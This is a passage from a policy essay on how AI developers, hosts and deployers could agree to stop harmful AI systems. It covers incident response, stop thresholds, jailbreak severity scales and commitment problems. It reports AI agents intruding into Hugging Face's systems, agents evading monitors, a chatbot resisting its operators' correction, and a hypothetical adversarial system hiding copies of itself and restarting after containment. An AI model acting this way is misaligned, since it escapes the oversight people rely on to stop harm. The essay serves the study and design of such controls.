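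OpenAI had full technical control of its agents, but for about a week it did not know that they were the intruders at Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but did not know whom to contact. An agreement in which OpenAI promised to halt its agents on request would not have helped Hugging Face, because it couldn't have known to ask OpenAI.

An agreement could cover this gap by requiring developers to search for the source of an attack. The victim would send a description of the attack to every developer that had signed, and each would have to check its own tests and customers' activity against it within a few hours. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July may have worked in a similar way, though the answer came four days later. A firm might be reluctant to search thoroughly if it could discover that it was to blame, so somebody would also have to check that the searches took place.

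Victims may also need help from developers' models. A security team using an AI system to reconstruct an attack has to give it malicious code and attack logs, which look much like the material that classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers block ambiguous security requests, including some that could well be defensive, and that the version it introduced after the June order produces more false alarms than the old one. The response to one incident could therefore make it harder for later victims to investigate attacks.

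*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. Restricting a model delays only people who have no other route to something equally good. Well-funded attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities or buy access through a middleman, whereas many defenders can't. In Commey's model, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access precisely when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The paper's illustrative figures, which are assumed rather than measured, are about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 for defenders. Commey stresses that restriction can still be the better policy, because it also keeps the model from casual criminals. But a company under attack has only hours to respond, so even a short refusal would be damaging. A stop procedure could address this with little effort by approving each member's investigators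 in advance for less restricted access, much as Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos 5.

### OpenAI changes its own procedure

OpenAI paused its testing after the intrusion while it improved the isolation of its test environments. AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so in a podcast interview. Nobody appears to have ordered the pause. It came after the attack was over, so it could prevent a repeat but didn't shorten the incident.

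OpenAI's later overhaul of its response system, with an automated monitor and a 30-minute limit, concerns incidents still in progress. Its most useful feature is that activity is paused if staff can't explain an alarm within that limit. Under an ordinary alarm, activity continues until somebody is confident enough to stop it. An engineer alone at night is unlikely to have that confidence, and OpenAI's rule doesn't require it. The drawback is that some work is interrupted whenever a harmless alarm takes longer than half an hour to explain. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove people from the decision.

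OpenAI's claim that the new monitoring would have caught the breach in advance deserves some caution, because the company made it after studying the attack, when it already knew the warning signs. Another attack may have different ones. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. The 30 minutes do not start if an agent can evade the monitor.

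Hugging Face would benefit from an early enough pause, but the procedure, as Axios describes it, doesn't let Hugging Face set off the alarm or require anyone to warn the company.

### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Two cases can't show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to find out using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a non-profit maintains. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his method and analysed the other 1,400. The Fable withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion happened too late to be included.

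Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident under the same written rules. They assessed whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance, and judged the hard cases himself. He discarded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

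Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80 per cent. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, more than any other group, for example when a developer withdrew its product. Agencies or governments ordered 58 and courts 41. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for 32. Platforms and cloud providers, which distribute or host systems, accounted for the other 34, fewer than 3 per cent of all the incidents.

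Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so "no stop" covers more than negligence. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver before anyone could have intervened. The same year a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as "no stop" because the harm was already complete.

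Perez then asked what had been missing. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632 a stop was conceivable but nobody was in a position to carry it out. He divided those according to whether the gap was legal or institutional, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, or technical, meaning that someone would first have had to build the means. Authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The balance depends heavily on the type of harm:

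| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The abstract, which Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026) reprinted in October, gives only the overall result, that the gap was legal or institutional in four out of five cases. The breakdown is more informative for a stop procedure because the result reverses for physical harm and also for agents, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Authority was the missing element in only five of the 35 incidents that involved an agent and had no stop available.

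Companies can give one another authority by contract, but a host cannot keep a promise to cut off an agent if it has no way to do so without bringing down everything else. Parties worried about agents would therefore have to promise to build and maintain their controls as well as to use them. The figures support this only weakly, because 23 of the 30 technical gaps involving agents concerned vehicles or robots. Only six concerned software agents, the kind that books lorries or breaks into servers.

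Agents were also stopped more often than systems that don't act independently, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent. Perez can't say whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines were more dangerous. He found resistance in only two of 1,213 cases: a robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

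The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for AI systems in general. When someone stops a system quietly and in time, there is little to report, so the database is less likely to include the case. The database also over-represents visible harms such as deepfakes compared with failures inside companies, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later.

Some of the classifications are also shaky. The two models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent, and they were also less consistent on autonomy and type of harm. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends on his initial choice to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, because he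 judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that nobody can reliably screen such content would classify many of these cases as missing technology instead. The breakdown by harm and autonomy was not among his registered hypotheses, and he calls it exploratory.

The 340 cases in which somebody could have stopped a system but didn't may be the most relevant to promises. The counts don't separate cases where that party failed to notice the harm, thought the evidence too weak, or preferred not to accept the losses from a shutdown. Hugging Face's intruders kept running because nobody who could have stopped them noticed the harm, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 online on the morning of 12 June largely because it thought the evidence too weak.

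## When to act, in what order, and when to resume

When Fable 5 was shut down, Anthropic and the government had never agreed on how strong the evidence for a shutdown had to be. If parties wait for proof, they will sometimes stop a dangerous system too late, but if they act on slight suspicion, they will often stop a harmless one and hurt everybody who was using it. No trigger avoids both errors, so the parties have to decide how much of one they will accept to reduce the other.

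### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose the parties must choose immediately between stopping a system and letting it run. Call the chance that the danger is real p, the harm that stopping would avoid H, and the cost of stopping C. If they stop, they lose C whether or not the danger was real. If they let the system run, they lose H if the danger was real and nothing if it wasn't, so their average loss is p × H. Stopping is the better choice when

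p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H.

Suppose the freight company's agent could do $2 billion of damage by working its way through the hauliers' computers. Stopping it would prevent all of that damage but cost $50 million in late deliveries and lost business. The threshold would then be $50 million ÷ $2 billion, or 2.5 per cent.

This threshold is probably lower than most people would guess. Parties that stop a system when the chance of disaster is exactly 2.5 per cent will be wrong 39 times out of 40. But 40 stops at $50 million each cost $2 billion, the same as the one disaster they prevent. If the chance is any higher, stopping is cheaper on average, even if most stops turn out to be unnecessary.

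The threshold is social because C and H include everyone's losses. A host that counted only its own refunds and legal risks would probably get a different threshold. H covers only the harm that stopping the agent would prevent, so it excludes payments the agent has already made and is small if another copy of the agent would carry on.

The formula is easy to abuse. If somebody claims that the possible harm is $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0025 per cent, and practically any alarm would justify a shutdown. The parties would do better to use the formula in advance, when choosing triggers for particular kinds of incident, than to argue about p and H during an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst kind of loss of control should compel decision-makers to treat it as a security priority. That is a good reason to prepare, but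 when to stop a particular system also depends on what the stop would cost.

Gruetzemacher proposes a related rule, that the damage needed to justify a containment measure should be of roughly the same order as the damage the measure would do. He is right to use C as the threshold, but he compares it with the damage from the incident without multiplying that damage by its likelihood. Applied literally to the invented figures, his rule would have responders wait until the agent had done about $50 million of damage. That might be a short wait if the harm builds up steadily, but it is far too long if the agent spends a week quietly collecting passwords and then uses them all at once.

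### A cheaper first step

The parties usually have more than two options. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the freight company can suspend the agent's logins and payments for $1 million while the rest of its service keeps running, and that this would prevent half the harm. The suspension is worth it when p × $1 billion exceeds $1 million, that is, when p is above 0.1 per cent. The company can therefore justify it at a probability 25 times lower than a complete stop would require.

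Once the narrow step is in place, the case for a complete stop is weaker. A complete stop would prevent the remaining $1 billion of harm at an extra cost of $49 million, which is worthwhile only if p is above 4.9 per cent. If p is between 0.1 and 4.9 per cent, the company should take only the narrow step. A cheap first step thus allows earlier action and makes needless shutdowns rarer, provided it works. If the agent has logins nobody knows about, suspending the known ones may prevent much less than half the harm.

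The parties could also investigate first. Suppose the invented $2 billion of harm would build up evenly over ten hours, and an hour's investigation would show for certain whether the danger was real. If it was, the parties would lose $200 million during that hour and another $50 million by stopping. If it wasn't, they would lose nothing. Investigating first therefore costs p × $250 million on average, while stopping immediately costs $50 million, so investigating first is better if p is below 20 per cent. If half the harm would occur within that hour, the threshold drops to just under 5 per cent.

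Real investigations are seldom conclusive, so these numbers overstate the value of waiting. Still, 2.5 per cent is only the point at which a complete stop becomes better than doing nothing. Whether a complete stop is also better than investigating first depends mainly on how quickly the harm grows.

### Events, experts and alarms

An agreement can't just require the parties to act when p exceeds 2.5 per cent, because each of them would estimate p differently. The trigger could instead be an observed event, such as an agent logging in to a system it has no permission to use, or the judgement of a few experts whom the parties have named in advance. It could also be an automatic alarm that software raises when some measurement passes a limit, such as 50 failed logins in a minute.

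The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of loss of control that could help in drafting event triggers: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Unauthorised acquisition of resources suits this purpose better than scheming because it leaves a record, such as a permission that nobody granted, whereas identifying scheming requires someone to judge what the system is trying to do.

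The institute's severity levels depend partly on how widespread the incidents are. Level 3, for example, requires several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses. A single agent in its first hour of misbehaviour would not usually reach that level, so the levels are a poor trigger for stopping one system. But the parties could make the other triggers more sensitive as the level rises.

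Suppose a haulier's clerk changes some prices by mistake and the haulier, in good faith, blames the agent. If a complaint alone triggers a shutdown, the host has to stop a harmless system. If the trigger is instead an unauthorised login recorded in the logs, the host can check them and dismiss the complaint. Experts could probably also establish that the complaint is false with a couple of phone calls, but after enough false reports they may start dismissing true ones. An automatic alarm doesn't depend on the haulier's report, but it can go off by mistake, for example when an agent keeps retrying an expired password.

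Forgery is more troublesome. If a host has promised to stop a server within minutes of a valid warning, anyone who can fake a valid warning can shut down a competitor. Forged logs can satisfy the exact wording of an event trigger. An attacker who knows how many failed logins set off an automatic alarm can pose as the agent and produce them. Experts might notice something odd, but an urgent caller with a cloned voice could fool them too.

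The parties can make warnings harder to forge by accepting them only through an authenticated channel and requiring at least one piece of evidence from a system that neither the accuser nor the agent controls. This independent evidence also helps when a misbehaving agent sends its operator false logs to appear harmless. A narrow first response reduces the incentive to forge a warning, since a forger who can cause a $1 million interruption gains less than one who can cause a $50 million shutdown.

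The parties may also hold different evidence, none of it decisive. Suppose the haulier sees strange logins and the host sees an unusual burst of traffic. Both start by thinking there is a one in 2,000 chance of serious danger, and each observation is 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. On its own evidence, each company would put the chance of danger at about 1 per cent, too low for a complete stop under the invented figures. If they share their evidence, and the two observations are independent, the estimate rises to about 17 per cent.

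An event trigger or automatic alarm that relies on one company's records will not catch this. A call between experts could, if their employers let them discuss customers' data and their own possible mistakes. The low threshold for the narrow step makes the problem less serious, because at 1 per cent either company would already have reason to suspend the agent's logins and payments.

### Scales for rating jailbreaks

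Anthropic has published an early draft of the jailbreak severity scale that it began with other companies after the dispute over Fable 5. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
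- How easily could an attacker find the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is always CJS-0. For any other jailbreak, assessors may raise the level given by the scores, for instance if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to downplay an awkward finding, but it does not prevent exaggeration.

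The scale fits p × H fairly well. The first two questions are about how much harm an attacker could do, and the other two are about how soon someone is likely to do it. The scores are added, which on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as the formula does. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", so the correspondence is loose.

A jailbreak's level can change over time because it depends on a comparison with available tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool did would have been serious. Today, when every scanner detects the flaw, the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. A stop procedure should also take available alternatives into account, because withdrawing a model prevents little harm if attackers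 can easily use something else. But an agreement that refers to a level would need to specify who updates the comparison, how often, and which other models count.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were sound, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably have been CJS-0. Officials might have rejected those tests, but the two sides would have been arguing over something an outside laboratory could check in a day or two, which is better than arguing over an undescribed threat to national security.

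The draft falls far short of a shutdown trigger. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not promised to withdraw the model at any severity level, and the draft places no duty on hosts. The draft also covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity, so the freight company's agent, which misbehaved without anyone jailbreaking it, would have no score.

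The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed with a similar scale in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score a jailbreak from zero to three on each factor, and the capability gain score limits how high or low the final rating can go. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards.

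The Forum's scale clearly resembles Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that one was based on the other. The Forum calls its scale version 1.0, is taking comments until 21 December, and advises against relying on it in the meantime. The parties to a stop procedure can therefore learn from both drafts, but they do not yet have a finished scale to cite.

### From the warning to a wider shutdown

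*Deployment Corrections* divides a developer's response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. A shared procedure has the same phases, but several companies have to act in each. Writing one is probably cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked coordinated frameworks and playbooks for incidents third among security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important. The rankings are opinions, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell services it recommends.

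The freight company and its suppliers might agree on the procedure below. The time limits are illustrative, though the half hour for confirmation matches the limit OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Whoever notices the harm calls the deployer, the developer and the host | Reply within 10 minutes | The caller tries each company's named deputy |
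| Confirmation | The deployer looks for an innocent explanation, and the developer or host checks a separate record | 30 minutes | The parties treat the warning as unexplained |
| Restriction | The deployer suspends the agent's logins and payments, and the developer limits its account | Within 10 minutes of a credible warning, without waiting for confirmation | The host blocks the agent's connections |
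| Suspension | The host stops the server if restriction fails or the named experts request it | 15 minutes | The data-centre operator switches off the machines |
| Wider shutdown | The developer withdraws the model, and every other host stops its copies | Two hours after the named executives decide | Their deputies decide, then the parties turn to the authorities |
| Preserving evidence | Everyone who acts keeps a record, and the host copies the state of the machine | From the first restriction onwards | The host deletes nothing |
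| Return to service | The developer and deployer apply, and an outside reviewer decides | Three days from a complete application | The system stays off |

Giving the warning may be the hardest step for an outsider. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak report to the right team. Its contributors had to rely on personal contacts that most researchers don't have. Anthropic runs an open channel for cyber jailbreaks but a closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, a difference the article attributes to outside pressure. A haulier has even less idea whom to call. The freight company could at least give every haulier a number that somebody answers at night. The agreement could also oblige whoever answers to alert all the other parties at once, because if each company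 waits for the previous one to pass the message on, a single unanswered call can delay the whole response.

Confirmation should require less than proof. The freight company is the best judge of whether there is an innocent explanation, because it knows what it asked the agent to do. But it also stands to lose money if the agent stops, and its logs may be false, so a second company should check independent evidence, such as the host's own record of network traffic. The narrow restriction is already in force during these checks, because a credible warning is generally enough to pass a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

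Suspending an agent can destroy evidence, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when it shuts down, and that memory may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. If the agent is already cut off from the network, the host can take a few minutes to copy the memory first. But the host should immediately stop an agent that is still doing damage, even though this erases the memory.

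A wider shutdown is harder to fit into a commercial agreement. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes:

- Class 0 covers local measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre.
- Class 1 involves substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting network links or disabling autonomous robots.
- Class 2 means the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure across wide areas, including electricity, with damage that he thinks would probably affect billions of people.

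The steps up to suspension fall within Class 0. Withdrawing one model from all its hosts can still be a targeted measure if each host stops only its own copies, but it would approach Class 1 if the hosts had to shut down large parts of their infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between. An incident too big for one data centre will probably involve many agents or copies, so responders are unlikely to need to restrict just two or three sites. The parties should therefore be ready to call every host that has the model at the same time rather than one by one. Companies could not sensibly promise one another a Class 2 response. Gruetzemacher reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity and wants the highest political authority to decide.

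If a party does not respond, the agent may not carry on, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and the next party may impose a narrow restriction. For a wider shutdown, a failure to respond should only pass the decision to another named person. Gruetzemacher considers protocols for near-hopeless situations that would default to Class 2 measures if responders could not reach the people who control the infrastructure. In an agreement between companies, such a default would be reckless because an ordinary telephone failure could trigger it.

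### Automatic action or human confirmation

An automatic control can act before anyone has read the alert, even if doing so would upset a large customer. *Deployment Corrections* favours automatic restrictions when a failure is moving quickly, or when a developer wants to be certain that crossing an announced threshold will trigger a response. It favours manual restrictions when monitoring or fixed thresholds have missed the problem, or when the decision needs careful thought.

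Human confirmation catches errors that the alarm's designers didn't foresee. Someone at the freight company would know that a sudden rise in bookings was the Christmas rush. People can also prevent one automatic stop from causing another. If the host cuts off the agent, the hauliers' systems may register hundreds of broken connections and raise their own alarms. The data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid in July 2026 triggered one another in much the same way.

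Gruetzemacher would choose between the two according to the cause. In an accidental loss of control, such as a feedback spiral among several agents, breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that responders can reset quickly. An adversarial system works against the people trying to contain it, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each step must be authorised, and none is relaxed until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

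Responders seldom know at the start which kind they face. An agent that changes hauliers' prices may be following a badly worded instruction or pursuing a goal of its own. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell the two apart, and that the distinction between the responses needs more work. A reasonable compromise for the narrow restriction is to trigger it automatically, as for an accident, but require a person to lift it, as for an adversary. False alarms would then take longer to clear, but that seems tolerable if each costs $1 million, and the deployer has a strong incentive to respond quickly because it is losing business.

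The case for automatic action weakens as the response gets broader. With the invented figures, a complete stop costs 50 times as much as the restriction, so an hour's investigation is usually worth the wait unless the harm is growing very fast. The restriction may already have stopped much of that harm, which leaves more time to decide. The best general rule seems to be automatic restriction, followed by human decisions about suspension and wider shutdown. An exception would be a system that could do most of its damage within minutes and that a narrow restriction could not contain. The parties would have to accept automatic suspension of such a system, along with the false alarms, or decide not to run it.

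Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that if someone tampers with the breaker, the system disconnects. This is right for an agent that books lorries, but disconnecting one that adjusts a hospital's oxygen flow may be more dangerous than leaving it connected. Nobody should connect that agent to such a breaker until something else can take over its work.

### Services that people depend on

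The usual substitute is an older model. Anthropic already does this for single requests. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could do the same for all of a model's traffic during a stop. If this reduced the hypothetical cost of a complete stop from $50 million to $10 million, the threshold would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that, in extreme cases, leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that society can survive it.

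But the older model has to be safe. Changing the model achieves nothing if the fault lies in the harness or in a stolen password. Two models from the same developer may also share a weakness, which is why *Deployment Corrections* includes the option of withdrawing earlier versions when it isn't clear that reverting to them would solve the problem. Customers also need to test the substitute beforehand, because software written for a new model may fail on an old one.

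Some customers may need an exemption from a restriction on a model. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Agents built on the model become practical for the first time, and journalists find that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms with narrow uses for the model. It informs its other customers by email and through their accounts, and contacts any safety-critical customers it had missed to arrange a fallback. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the culprits and tightens its tracking.

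The exemption works because the danger comes from other users. If the model itself is misbehaving, an ambulance service's copy is as suspect as any other, and the service needs a substitute. An exemption also gives attackers a reason to break into the exempt customer's account. The list of exemptions should therefore be short, apply only to named uses, and not cover incidents in which the model is harmful even when an honest customer uses it.

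Users should normally hear about a stop before it happens, so that a dispatcher, for example, can print the day's routes. But an agent that can read its operator's email can also read a warning sent there. The deployer should therefore probably impose the narrow restriction first and tell users immediately afterwards. Before a complete stop, it can use the period of restriction to warn the customers who would suffer most, by telephone or another channel that the agent can't see.

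### Evidence for a restart

If the alarm was false, the restart should be quick. Once the deployer has explained what happened and a second company has checked the explanation, the restriction can end within minutes. A slow recovery would raise C and make everyone more reluctant to act the next time.

After a real incident, the parties should remove the cause before they lift the restrictions. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, they will be back where they were before containment. Removing the cause may be as simple as disabling the channel the agents used to coordinate if the incident was an accident, but it could be very hard if the system is adversarial. He imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions seem to be easing. He concedes that the only sure way to prevent a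 return is to keep the containment in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, and he doubts that anyone would do either short of an existential disaster.

No AI system is known to have done anything this elaborate, but the example shows why good behaviour during a stop proves little. A system that is cut off from everything has few ways to misbehave. Better evidence would include the following:

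- The developer can explain the fault and reproduce it in an isolated copy of the system.
- The fix prevents the fault in repeated tests, including tests that the developer didn't design.
- The deployer has replaced every password the agent could have used and closed any account it created.
- The hosts have searched for other copies and stopped those they found.
- A reviewer who doesn't work for the developer or the deployer has examined all of this.

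*Deployment Corrections* offers some support for the last requirement, since its strongest measures include a ban on redeploying a model until an independent review approves it. A reviewer is useful because both applicants lose money while they wait. The host has less at stake in the restart and could delay it indefinitely out of caution, so it should not have a veto. If the reviewer approves, the host restarts the server.

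The reviewer can use the original formula to decide when to resume, without being certain that the danger has gone. H is now the harm that another day's shutdown would prevent, and C is the cost of that day. Losses from earlier days don't count because they can't be recovered. When the possible harm is very large, the system has to stay off until p is very small, which is in effect the high bar that *Deployment Corrections* sets for catastrophic failures.

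Service can also return in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" in which a system runs for diagnosis until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The freight company's agent might spend its first days back drafting bookings for a person to approve, with no access to payments or to the hauliers' computers. If it still tries to log in to a haulier's computer, the parties learn that the fix failed before the agent can change another price.

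## Whether a single party would keep its promise

The freight company's procedure gives the host 15 minutes to stop the server if a narrower restriction fails. The host would then have to cut off a paying customer because of a warning that may be false. It may be tempted to wait for better evidence, even if it meant to comply when it signed.

### Why good plans become unattractive

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan beforehand can be a poor choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government says it won't pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they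 build and the government pays. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

A host's promise can fail in the same way. Suppose customers choose the host partly because it has promised to stop dangerous agents quickly. The host benefits from the promise when they sign, but keeping it during an incident only hurts the host. The customers may also behave like the people on the flood plain. If they doubt that the host would ever switch off their agents, they won't arrange a substitute, and a stop will then do so much damage that the host has a good excuse not to carry it out. If they believe the promise, they will prepare, so a stop will do less damage and the promise will be easier to keep.

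Thomas Schelling, another economist, had looked for ways out of such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argues that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose later. He describes a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. He also points out that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a company if no court could make it repay.

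### Willingness, ability and belief

To keep its promise, a host must be both willing and able to shut the system down. It needs a control that works and someone on duty with the authority to use it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order but had no way to cut off only foreign users. A company may also have a working off switch but not intend to use it.

It also matters whether the other parties believe the host would keep its promise, because they plan accordingly. A haulier that wrongly trusts the host may neglect its own defences, and one that wrongly distrusts it may pay for protection it doesn't need. The host can demonstrate its ability to stop an agent more easily than its willingness. It can invite the hauliers to watch it switch off a dummy agent, but they would learn little about whether it would stop a large customer's agent, because the host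 loses almost nothing by stopping a dummy.

### What the host stands to lose

Suppose the host is able to stop the agent. Let c be the cost of stopping to the host itself, and s the share of the avoidable harm that would fall on the host. As before, p is the chance that the danger is real and H is the harm that stopping would avoid. If the host breaks its promise, there is a chance d that somebody finds out, in which case it pays a penalty F. A host that cares only about money keeps its promise if

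c ≤ p × s × H + d × F.

In the invented freight case, the harm H is $2 billion and a complete stop costs everyone together $50 million. Suppose the host bears $20 million of that cost, in refunds and lost business, and the evidence has raised p, the probability of harm, to 30 per cent. Stopping is clearly worthwhile for society, since it avoids $600 million of harm on average. But if only 1 per cent of the harm would fall on the host, stopping saves the host an average of 30% × 1% × $2 billion, or $6 million, which is $14 million less than it costs the host to stop.

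A penalty, F, can close the $14 million gap. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, F has to be at least $28 million for the expected penalty to reach $14 million.

Without a penalty, this host would stop the agent only if it was certain of the danger, because 1 per cent of $2 billion equals the $20 million that stopping would cost it. Society would prefer a complete stop to doing nothing once the probability of danger reached 2.5 per cent. The penalty would have to be $39 million to make the host act at that point.

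These results depend heavily on d. If nobody checks whether the host obeyed a warning unless a disaster follows, the chance of detection can be no higher than the chance of disaster. With the same invented figures, the penalty would have to be about $47 million when p is 30 per cent, and $780 million when p is 2.5 per cent. Many hosts could not pay $780 million, and a company can't lose more than it has. A penalty therefore works much better if somebody can discover a breach even when no disaster follows.

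The narrow restriction is less of a problem. In the invented case, suspending the agent's logins and payments costs $1 million and prevents half the harm. Suppose the host could achieve the same by blocking the agent's connections, entirely at its own expense. At a p of 30 per cent, it would still save $3 million on average, so it would act without the threat of a penalty. Promises to stop a system completely need the most support.

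### What the formula leaves out

Reputation works much like F, because the host loses its good name only if people find out that it broke its promise. But reputation can also discourage a host from keeping its promise. Many customers choose a host for its reliability, and they may leave one known for switching off customers' systems, even if every shutdown was justified.

People at a company may keep its promise out of conscience, even if nobody would detect a breach. For example, someone at the host may stop an agent because it is inside a hospital's computers, however much the host would have to refund. Real companies are therefore probably more trustworthy than the formula suggests, but outsiders can't easily tell how much more, and the conscientious employees may change jobs.

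The formula also treats the host as a single decision-maker, when the decision may fall to an engineer on a night shift. Managers will notice $20 million in refunds but may never learn of the disaster the engineer prevented. A clear written instruction helps even if it carries no penalty, because it protects the engineer from blame for following it.

Finally, the host estimates p itself. A company that would lose $20 million if it believed a warning has a reason to find the warning unconvincing, and its managers may do so sincerely. When officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the company thought the evidence was too weak. It was probably right, but a company in its position might well have thought so even if the evidence had been strong enough.

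### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-documented case of a developer giving up a burdensome promise concerns the development of new models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safety measures to levels of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant yet.

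The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives as the reason that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It still promises to delay, but only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors.

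Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders the crew not to untie him however much he begs. Anthropic had no equivalent of the crew, because its own leadership could change the policy.

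In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending the change to Anthropic's policy, one commenter reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. The commenter argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He added that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses for cases where a less careful developer was about to overtake.

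Anthropic does not seem to have broken its promise in the narrow sense. It announced the change openly and wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced on, had not yet arisen. But this is little comfort to anyone who was relying on the promise, because the critics are right that a promise gives little assurance if the promiser can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that does not commit it to pausing.

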